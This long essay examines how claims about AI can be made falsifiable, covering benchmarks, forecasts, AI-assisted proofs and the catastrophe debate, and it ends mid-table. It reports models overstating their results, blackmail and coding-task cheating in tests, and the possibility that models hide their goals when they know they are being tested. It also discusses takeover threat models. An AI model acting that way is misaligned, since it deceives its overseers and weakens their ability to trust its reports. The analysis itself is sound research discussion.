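When a model fails, its defenders often say that the user gave it the wrong prompt. This is an ad hoc rescue if they can't say what the right prompt would have been. But the excuse is sometimes true. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a version of ARC, a puzzle benchmark, in which the model takes a series of actions. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the older actions too. With a set-up that kept the reasoning and condensed the old actions, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

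"Wrong set-up" was a good excuse here because it came with a specific change that anyone could make before rerunning the test. Once the change is made, the excuse no longer applies, so if somebody complains about the 38.3%, the defenders need a new explanation and have to test that one too.

"The next version will do it" is harder to judge. Many such promises about AI have come true, so sceptics are unwise to laugh at them. But no release can refute a promise about "the next version", because there is always another one after it. The promise becomes testable when it names a particular version and task, as in "The version released this spring will find the termination clause in leases over 80 pages."

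The sceptic's usual excuse is that the model had only memorised the answer. This is worth considering, because a test of new abilities rests on the auxiliary assumption that the answers weren't in the training data. It is also easy to check by writing new questions. If the model answers those too, the sceptic may reply that something similar must have been in the data somewhere. A sceptic who would say this about any question is like Flew's explorer, who goes on believing in an invisible gardener whatever the tests show.

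Some people build an excuse into their forecasts. Ben Hoffman forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* that a problem in using language models to learn languages would remain unsolved at the end of 2026, though he expected "workarounds that involve lowered standards". He may well be right, but unless he states his standards in advance, he could dismiss any apparent solution as a workaround.

### A product that changes before anyone can repeat the test

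Companies keep updating their models, sometimes without changing the name. A sceptic posts a question that a model got wrong. A week later the model gets it right, and an enthusiast says the first report was a mistake or the problem is fixed. The sceptic says the company patched that one question after seeing the post. If the old version is no longer available, nobody can check whether the first report was accurate.

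The sceptic's theory about the patch is still testable. If the company patched only that question, the model should still fail on ten new questions of the same kind. The only real protection for the first report is to name the dated version in the claim and keep that version available. Open models have an advantage here because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the same model years later.

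### "Some prompt" and "no prompt"

Even when every word in a claim is defined, the claim's logical form limits what tests can show. "Some prompt makes the model do X" has the same form as "AGI will arrive", and "no prompt makes the model do X" has the same form as "AGI will never arrive".

| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some prompt makes the model do X | One success | No number of failures |
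| No prompt makes the model do X | No number of failures | One success |
| For every task, some prompt works | No number of tests | No number of tests |
| One of these 20 prompts makes the model do X, with one try each | One success | 20 failures |

The third form is the claim that for every task t there is a prompt p that works (∀t ∃p). People are in effect making this claim when they answer every failure with "you're prompting it wrong." Testing can't prove it, because success on one task doesn't show that the others can be done, and can't refute it, because an untried prompt might still work.

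A limit on attempts makes the claim testable. The claim with 20 named prompts can be tested in an afternoon, and so can "a paralegal with a day's training will get the clause within three tries". Twenty failures wouldn't refute the unlimited claim, since a 21st prompt might work. But the property company has no use for a prompt that nobody in its office will ever find, so it should care about the limited claim. One success shows that the model can do X but not that it usually does, because models generally generate words partly at random, and the same prompt may work once and then fail nine times.

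The unlimited claim matters more for safety. Suppose a company says that no prompt will get its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Attackers may try thousands of prompts, and a single success would refute the claim, though no number of failures would prove it.

### Mossel's refutability gap

These problems all appear in reports that AI has made scientific discoveries. In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that reports of reasoning and discovery by large language models aren't rigorous scientific claims, because outsiders lack what they would need to refute them.

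He gives four reasons. Companies keep much of their training data private, so a result that looks new may already be there in different words or another language. Models change continuously, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment. Researchers generally don't publish their exchanges with the model, so readers can't see how much of the idea came from the researchers. They are also less likely to report failures than successes, and they don't show what they would have achieved with the same resources and no AI, so readers can't tell how much the AI helped.

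Mossel wants four things made public before anyone accepts an AI discovery as scientifically valid: the code that trained the model, all of its training data in searchable form, its design and weights, and the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery. These demands would deal with the first three problems but not the fourth. The log would leave out exchanges that led nowhere. Disclosure also can't show what the researchers would have done without AI, because someone has to run a comparison to find that out.

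A bigger weakness is that Mossel more or less equates refutability with reproducibility. He writes that refutability "requires full disclosure and transparency" so that others can repeat the work. But people can often refute a result without repeating the process that produced it, as his own examples show. In 2022, Google DeepMind presented algorithms for multiplying matrices found by its system AlphaTensor. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In 2023, researchers announced that another system, GNoME, had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures, and experts objected that a significant portion were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. The critics could make both objections by studying the matrices and the crystals, without the models' weights.

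Mossel's argument works better against claims about what a model did by itself. He discusses a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to improve candidate solutions over many rounds, to 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limit on time. But he objects that many of the problems had known or partial solutions in the literature, that the team didn't publish the full history of prompts and failures, that insights may have leaked between people working at the same time, and that nobody reported the total computing cost. Another mathematician doesn't need this information to check a bound that AlphaEvolve produced, but does need it to check the claim that AlphaEvolve found the bound without help.

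Mossel also cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 experiment by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. Models of that time scored highly on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, but in Mossel's account their performance collapsed when Mirzadeh's team changed the names or the numbers in the problems. He takes this as strong evidence of "approximate retrieval rather than robust logical reasoning". This is a sensible test of the "only memorised" excuse, because changing the numbers will trip up a pupil who has learned the answers by heart but not one who can do the sums. But the result is about models from 2024, so someone who thinks that the models of late 2026 only retrieve answers would need to test those models.

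### What the proofs of autumn 2026 settle

The best evidence against that view came in the autumn after Mossel's paper. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. He worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

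Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, must grow exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) recounts that this proof also came with a Lean check and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Nobody needed training data, weights or transcripts to test these results. A single failed step in Lean would have invalidated either proof, and no step failed. The proofs also avoid Mossel's worry about novelty, because the problems had no published solutions for a model to copy. The models surely drew on known techniques, as every mathematician does. A sceptic could call the proofs a clever recombination of existing ideas. But unless the sceptic says which problems a system that only recombines ideas could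 never solve, that claim is as hard to refute as the claim that the models understand.

How much of the work the models did themselves is a separate question, and for that Mossel's request for transcripts is still a good one. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Only a record of the collaboration could contradict that claim. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which presents the company's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Lean can confirm that the algorithm works, but somebody would have to read the logs to check that no human contributed to it.

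Failed attempts matter for some claims and not for others. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that people working with Claude can settle a famous open problem, even if they had failed on a thousand others. Any estimate of how often they succeed would have to include those failures.

### Tests with an answer the model hasn't seen

Researchers can test whether a model can match a discovery that people made after its training ended, without waiting for AI to solve a famous problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe one such test by Epoch AI. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which an AI model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch asked models that had never seen the paper on this technique to invent one that would improve results by as much.

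The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test contradicts the claim that AI can match a recent human innovation unaided, at least for these models, this task and this budget. But it covers only one innovation, and probably a good one, since Epoch chose a technique known to work. Many human researchers would also fail to come up with it, so a fair comparison would include some of them.

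Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique. Tests like this soon stop being useful because the answer becomes part of the training data. MINT Research describes another approach by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. CRUX has AI agents work on questions from research that its human authors haven't yet published, and those authors then grade the agents' papers. The authors rejected the papers. CRUX's own researchers had recorded their predictions before the agents started, which makes it hard for them to claim afterwards that they had expected the result.

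In the same few months, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and fell well short of a new training technique. Given those results, "AI can do research" and "AI can't do research" both look careless, because they leave out which research is meant and how much help the AI gets.

### Making "general intelligence" testable

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

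Graders would check that the system's theory accounts for Mercury's orbit and predicts the full bending of starlight. Einstein's 1911 calculation gave only about half the correct bending, so the system couldn't copy the right figure from him. The main auxiliary assumption is that no later text gets into the training data, for example through a modern preface to an old physics book.

A pass would be very impressive. A failure would be difficult to interpret, because almost every human would fail too, and because too little text may survive from before 1911 to train a capable model. Hassabis's test could therefore show that a system has an ability most people would call general intelligence, but it couldn't show that a system lacks it. A sceptic who wants a test that AI could fail would need to choose something ordinary people can do.

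Some forecasters define a milestone by what an employer would choose instead of using the term "general intelligence". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is narrower and people are less likely to argue about what it means, although a company will probably never face exactly that choice.

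### Whether claims of catastrophe are theology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if people use anything like current methods to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, it will have strange goals and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this way of arguing is "more theology than science". They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they say in their opening, their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

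Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes some testable predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence of a hostile superintelligence that already exists. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what current training methods produce, but its main chapter on the subject relies on a dialogue between two aliens and a story about a fictional company. Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior in current models because developers trained the models to seem friendly, and many different goals could lead an AI to play that role. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

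Barnett and colleagues have specific reasons for the comparison with theology. They apply the term to a theory about all-powerful beings that don't exist, supported by long chains of abstract reasoning and by parables, and ending in either salvation or extinction. They say they wouldn't call belief in a flat earth theological, since it at least starts from observation.

Barnett and colleagues undermine the rest of this criticism when they also argue that the evidence counts *against* Yudkowsky and Soares. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by current models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that people blackmail and cheat too, so the list fits "human drives" better. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch one doing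 so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly, which is a different fault from being unfalsifiable. Popper distinguished the two faults when he criticised psychoanalysis and Marxism. Barnett and colleagues also say it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their earlier claims or had always kept them vague. It makes some difference, because they could fix vague claims by rewording them but would have to admit a mistake if they had reinterpreted them.

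Their best point is about evidence that seems to count in only one direction. Suppose someone gives the "alien drives" theory a 50% chance, and thinks blackmail in tests is 90% likely if the theory is true and 60% likely if it is false. Seeing blackmail should raise their confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%, and not seeing it should lower their confidence to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. These two confidence levels, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). So if Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support for the theory, they must also count its absence as evidence against it, though perhaps only weak evidence.

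### Hard to test now, or untestable in principle

The book's title, read literally, is falsifiable. If somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods and people are still alive ten years later, the title is false. The claim needs a definition of superintelligence and a time limit, or a defender could say that the machine wasn't superintelligent or that it hadn't acted yet. But the decisive test is to build a superintelligence, which nobody should want to do if there is a fair chance that the claim is true.

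Yudkowsky and Soares make a slightly weaker claim than their book's title. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they write that the title doesn't express "complete certitude" and that they mean it the way one would warn a friend who is about to drink poison. In *Resources for Part II* they say that the book's long story about an AI destroying humanity "isn't a prediction". So it would be unfair to count the story against them if events go differently, but it can't count as evidence for them either.

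Their defenders reply that some dangers would appear only in more capable systems. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that if people can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a future AI could too, even if current models can't. A critic who signs as S.K. argues that no current model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If so, good behaviour by current models would be only weak evidence of how more capable ones would behave.

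This seems right, but it also makes bad behaviour by weak models weaker evidence for the defenders. Nor does it explain why there should be no signs in between. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, as Microsoft can today. If so, people could check whether models misbehave more as they become more capable. S.K. objects that advanced models probably know when people are testing them, and may hide what they want. They may, but anyone who uses this to explain a clean result should name a method that could expose the deception, such as reading a model's internal workings. Otherwise they are protecting the claim from refutation with another qualification, like the believer in the invisible gardener.

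### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky also answers people who ask for early predictions by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the paths to them. For example, a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to guess any of its moves. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, about one in a billion billion.

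In these cases, however, people have good evidence for the endpoint from thousands of earlier games and atoms, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. Theories about the distant future usually imply something about the nearer future too. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the earth can say where in the sky it should appear next month, and a climate scientist who forecasts warming by 2100 also has figures for 2040. Yudkowsky may not be able to say which company will build the fatal AI, or when. But very high confidence in the ending should come from a theory that also makes some distinctive predictions about what happens before it.

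A prediction needs to be distinctive, because it earns little credit if everyone already expected the result. In the forum discussion, another commenter objects to crediting Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI models would exploit badly chosen rewards. In 1998, before Yudkowsky had written about friendly AI, researchers described a simulation in which they rewarded an AI for cycling towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

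Critics also point to Yudkowsky's record. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That is a reason to take his confidence less seriously, but his argument could still be sound.

### Whether falsifiability is symmetric

Optimists about AI often ask pessimists for falsifiable predictions, and some pessimists answer that the optimists have none either. These pessimists see falsifiability as a relation between two rival claims. If two forecasters agree about the weather until Friday and disagree only about Saturday, nothing before Saturday can help anyone choose between them. Similarly, if a pessimist and an optimist both expect rapid progress and disagree only about how it ends, their views can't be tested against each other until the end.

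Their opponents reply that whether a claim is falsifiable, in the standard sense of the word, doesn't depend on what anybody else believes, and that one of two opposite claims can be falsifiable while the other isn't. For example, "AGI will never arrive" is falsifiable, but "AGI will arrive" isn't.

Both sides are right about what they describe, and Popper's usage favours the second. But the first group has the stronger practical argument. If no result expected before superintelligence would distinguish "it will kill us" from "it will be fine", then the lack of results can't favour "it will be fine". People then have to judge by how plausible each claim seemed to begin with. Barnett and colleagues point out that engineers made cars and planes safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if people survive the first serious failure.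 As S.K. remarks, even a 20% chance of extinction would be a good reason not to build superintelligence, so people who want to stop AI development don't need to prove the book's title.

An earlier argument about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* went much the same way. In the discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one commenter conceded that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true, but called it unfalsifiable only in the weak sense that applies to "almost every book about almost everything". That defence is fair for most books, but a book that calls for governments to halt an industry should meet a higher standard.

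Some people have looked for disagreements they could settle sooner. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing to find out what drove their disagreement. If both sides name an event in the next few years that would change their minds, their claims can be tested without waiting to see whether AI causes extinction.

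Bets are another way to do this, but a pessimist who bets on the end of the world can't collect after winning. Two people in the forum discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay tried to solve this by having the optimist pay first. Under one proposal, the optimist would pay $1,000 immediately and receive $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth, at the end of 2034 if nothing drastic had happened. They also had to allow for the chance that the pessimist wouldn't pay. They hadn't settled the terms when the pessimist asked for a month or two to think about the numbers.

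### Forecasts with dates

A few forecasters who take catastrophe seriously have made claims that can be tested much sooner. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon surpasses people. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be concrete and quantitative. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates, by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. These are consistent, because if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will still probably arrive in a different one.

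The following February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%, while most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75% even in February, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that average was a worse guide. Independent grading would be better still, but they published a result showing that their scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred, and few people on any side of the argument have done as much.

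Their forecasts have since changed. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been tracking the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In August, they admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what length would mark an Automated Coder, or whether any length would. They now preferred to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

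On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast depends a good deal on a rough estimate.

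If AI companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027, that will count against the forecast. It won't strictly refute the forecast, because "likely" allows for failure, just as one missed clause doesn't refute a claim about a 5% miss rate. Fifteen failures among twenty things a forecaster called "likely" would be much stronger evidence against the forecaster. The forecast would already look doubtful in the summer of 2027 if AI were speeding up research no more than it was in November 2026.

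Two parts of the forecast could still make it hard to refute. The definition depends on what a company "would rather" do, and companies may keep researchers for reasons unrelated to how good the AI is. The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition is reasonable, since a government could halt the work, but the forecasters should say beforehand whether, for instance, a two-month pause at one company would count.

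Frequent updates can also hide a failed forecast. Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and the August and November updates include reasons for the revisions. But if forecasters revise the date every few months, their latest forecast is always too recent to have failed. In January 2028, readers should therefore grade the forecast of 10 November 2026 as it stood that day, even if the group has since revised it.

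## Stating a claim so that a benchmark can contradict it

Unlike a forecast, a claim about what a model can do today can be tested now, usually by running a benchmark. But a score can contradict the claim only if someone has said which scores would count against it, and "this assistant understands leases" isn't tied to any particular score.

### From a sentence to a test

Suppose the supplier of the property company's assistant claims that it understands leases. Understanding is a construct, a quality that testers want to measure but can't observe directly, so the supplier has to define it. Understanding a lease could mean being able to work out what each side must do in a given situation. It helps to add what doesn't count, such as copying out a clause word for word.

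The supplier then needs tasks that represent this ability. The question "The rent is three weeks late. What may the landlord do?" suits the definition better than "Which page has the termination clause?" The supplier should pick the leases at random from the company's files, since the ten already scanned may be the tidiest. It also has to fix the operating conditions, such as English commercial leases under 50 pages, a named model version and a fixed set of instructions.

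The scoring rule is easy to get wrong. ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, allowed a program five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, imagine a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would get full marks. One that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get none, even if the photograph showed a dog in a street.

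The claim also needs a threshold and a failure condition. The supplier could say, "A lawyer will mark the answers to 200 questions, and if fewer than 180 are right, we'll stop saying that the assistant understands leases." If only 140 are right, the claim has failed by the supplier's own rule. But the questions may not have tested understanding. The assistant might have lost 40 marks because the answer format was too strict. An assistant might also get 190 right because most leases are similar, then do badly on the first unusual one. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Without it, neither a high score nor a low one is good evidence about understanding.

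### What benchmark designers leave out

Few benchmark designers take all of these steps. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to screen out the irrelevant ones, which left 522 for people to check. The 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

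Most of the articles (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. In 12% of cases the designers took all their test items from data that was easy to get, and in another 27% they took some of them from such data. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure appeared in 53%.

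Some of these figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most quoted ones.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review to support its view that many benchmarks are "largely useless". That goes too far, because a test may still be good even if its designer gives no argument for it. Such a test is like a claim that nobody has checked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful about the 16% figure, and concludes that many comparisons lack the analysis needed for strong claims, though not every reported difference is noise.

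Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they are measuring, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, and admit the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for test items to leak into training data, compare models statistically, study the errors that models make, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure. Exams that forbid calculators, for example, aren't representative of arithmetic in general because they use numbers that make it easy, so a model's score on one doesn't show how it would handle awkward numbers.

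Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Its designers wrote new questions, stated which ability they meant to test, and gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't look like failures of reasoning. They didn't keep a private set of questions or analyse the errors. Bean's team consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less sure that it tests "logical reasoning". A low score would therefore contradict "this model can do school mathematics" fairly directly, but it would contradict "this model reasons" only if combined with an account of how reasoning relates to scores.

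### Three accounts of "this model reasons"

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three of their answers and applies them to language models, whose capabilities can't be observed directly either.

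Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of predicted relations between measures. A standard theory of human abilities treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In Freiesleben's example, people who reason well should also tend to have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it), but needn't have much emotional intelligence. To apply the network to AI models, researchers would test many models on all these abilities. The results would count against the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning if its scores didn't rise with working-memory scores, or if they tracked emotional-intelligence scores just as closely.

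A mismatch wouldn't show whether the benchmark was poor or the human theory didn't fit models, a difficulty Duhem raised about all tests. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. That is sensible while benchmarks are as loosely made as Bean's team found, but it also gives anyone with a favourite theory an excuse to keep it. They should say beforehand which results would make them give up the theory rather than blame the benchmark.

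A predicted correlation can also appear when the claim behind it is false. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that any two benchmarks will correlate because strong models do well on nearly everything. The predicted link with working memory would then appear even if the reasoning benchmark measured only model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a common statistical method for extracting abilities from tables of scores often extracts something close to model size. Kearns's alternative assumes that size affects abilities and that abilities affect scores, with some measurement error. It fitted public leaderboard results better than the common method, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method adapted from scaling laws. Anyone testing a nomological network for models should therefore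 remove the effect of size first.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted the question from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. In their argument-based account, a user states the conclusion, lists everything that must be true for the score to support it, and looks for evidence on each point. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference. Someone who concludes from a score that a model reasons has to assume that the model would do as well on new questions of the same kind and on other reasoning tests, and that those tests cover what "reasoning" means. Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, which can collapse if any one span fails.

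If one of these assumptions is false, the score is no evidence that the model can reason, though the model may still be able to. The argument-based account therefore lets critics refute the claim "this score shows that the model reasons". This is often the claim that matters, since the score is usually the speaker's only evidence.

Denny Borsboom's causal account is stricter. For a test to measure reasoning, reasoning must exist in the model, and differences in reasoning must cause differences in the score. Suppose researchers found the part of a network that does the reasoning and switched it off. If the score stayed the same, the test wasn't measuring reasoning. If they could show that no part of the network did any reasoning, "this model reasons" would be false however high the score.

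This would be the clearest refutation, but nobody can do it yet. According to Freiesleben, researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly traced narrow behaviours, such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. But cruder causal experiments are easy. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that researchers can give the same model the same question with the answer options in a different order. If the score changes a lot, something other than reasoning is helping to cause it.

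### Checking that a score doesn't measure something else

Suppose the supplier adds a feature that estimates the chance of each lease ending in a dispute. If the estimate mostly reflects the lease's length, the company is paying for little more than a page count. Psychologists say a test has discriminant validity if it doesn't measure things it isn't supposed to measure. For example, a questionnaire for depression should do more than pick out people with anxiety.

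*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The main example is an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed in law school. Nobody can measure success directly, so the paper uses three permissible proxies, or acceptable stand-ins: above-median first-year grades, above-median overall grades, and passing the bar exam. An impermissible proxy is something the algorithm shouldn't predict, such as an applicant's race or gender.

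The test compares losses, which are penalties for wrong predictions. With the usual log loss, a program that gave probability *p* to what actually happened pays −ln *p*, so it pays 0.11 if it gave 90% and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The algorithm has discriminant validity, in Coston's sense, if

E[loss on the impermissible proxy] > E[loss on each permissible proxy],

where E means the average over the whole population. It must predict every acceptable outcome better than it predicts race. Some ability to predict race is allowed, because race and grades may be correlated for historical reasons.

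An algorithm trained on grades produces scores that look like probabilities of good grades, so a score of 0.6 is a poor estimate of the chance that someone is white. Coston therefore calibrates the scores first, using held-out data to fit a separate curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability of that outcome. She then ranks the four losses for each applicant from lowest to highest and averages the rank of the impermissible proxy across applicants. Finally, she repeatedly shuffles the four losses within each applicant and recalculates the average. The algorithm passes if the real average rank is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

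Coston's simplest algorithm used applicants' scores on the law school admission test and their undergraduate grades. Gender was the hardest of the four outcomes to predict for 46% of applicants and the easiest for only 2%, so the algorithm passed for gender. Race was the easiest to predict for 91% of applicants, so it didn't pass for race. Coston also tried a possible remedy, a version trained so that its internal workings would reveal as little as possible about race, but that didn't pass for race either.

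The race result is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After calibration, an algorithm that gave every applicant a random score would put everybody's chance of being white at 93%, for an average loss of about 0.25, and everybody's chance of above-median grades at 50%, for a loss of 0.69. It would seem to predict race much better than grades, although its scores carried no information about either. Calibration doesn't prevent such effects of base rates (how common each outcome is), although Coston writes that it does. This may be why the remedy failed, even though it had reduced the correlation between score and race from 0.39 to 0.10.

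The same paper has better evidence for concern about the simplest algorithm. A randomly chosen white applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time, while a randomly chosen applicant with above-median first-year grades scored higher than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. These comparisons don't depend on how many applicants were white. For gender the figure was 50%, the same as chance, which supports the pass.

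An algorithm that fails Coston's test may still be valid. Her procedure treats an algorithm as invalid unless there is strong evidence that it is valid. It limits the chance of passing an invalid algorithm to 5%, but doesn't limit the chance of failing a valid one, which can easily happen if the sample is small. Suppose 10 out of 100 algorithms are invalid, and the test fails all 10 along with 40 of the valid ones. Only a fifth of the algorithms that fail are then invalid. After a failure, Coston advises collecting more data and then asking whether the task makes sense. She warns against adjusting the model until it passes.

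Her second example shows that a pass would prove little. American courts have used scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Using records from one Florida county, Coston tested whether the scores predicted re-arrest within two years better than they predicted being under 25 or being Black. COMPAS clearly failed for age, though base rates probably affected this result too, since only about 31% of defendants were under 25 even in the highest-scoring quarter. It narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

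If it had passed, the scores might still have predicted crime poorly. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the police arrest members of some groups more readily than others. The records also left out defendants who stayed in jail, although courts would use the scores on them too.

### How the scoring rule changes the claim

"The model can count the mugs in a photograph" could mean that it sometimes, usually or always counts them correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) scores the same answers in ways that correspond to these three claims. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

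The ordinary score is the share of tries that were right. For the strictest score, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 in all, are all right. If a model got *c* of its six tries at a question right, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C counts the possible selections. That is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer in 24 tries reduces it from 1 to 1/3.

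| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
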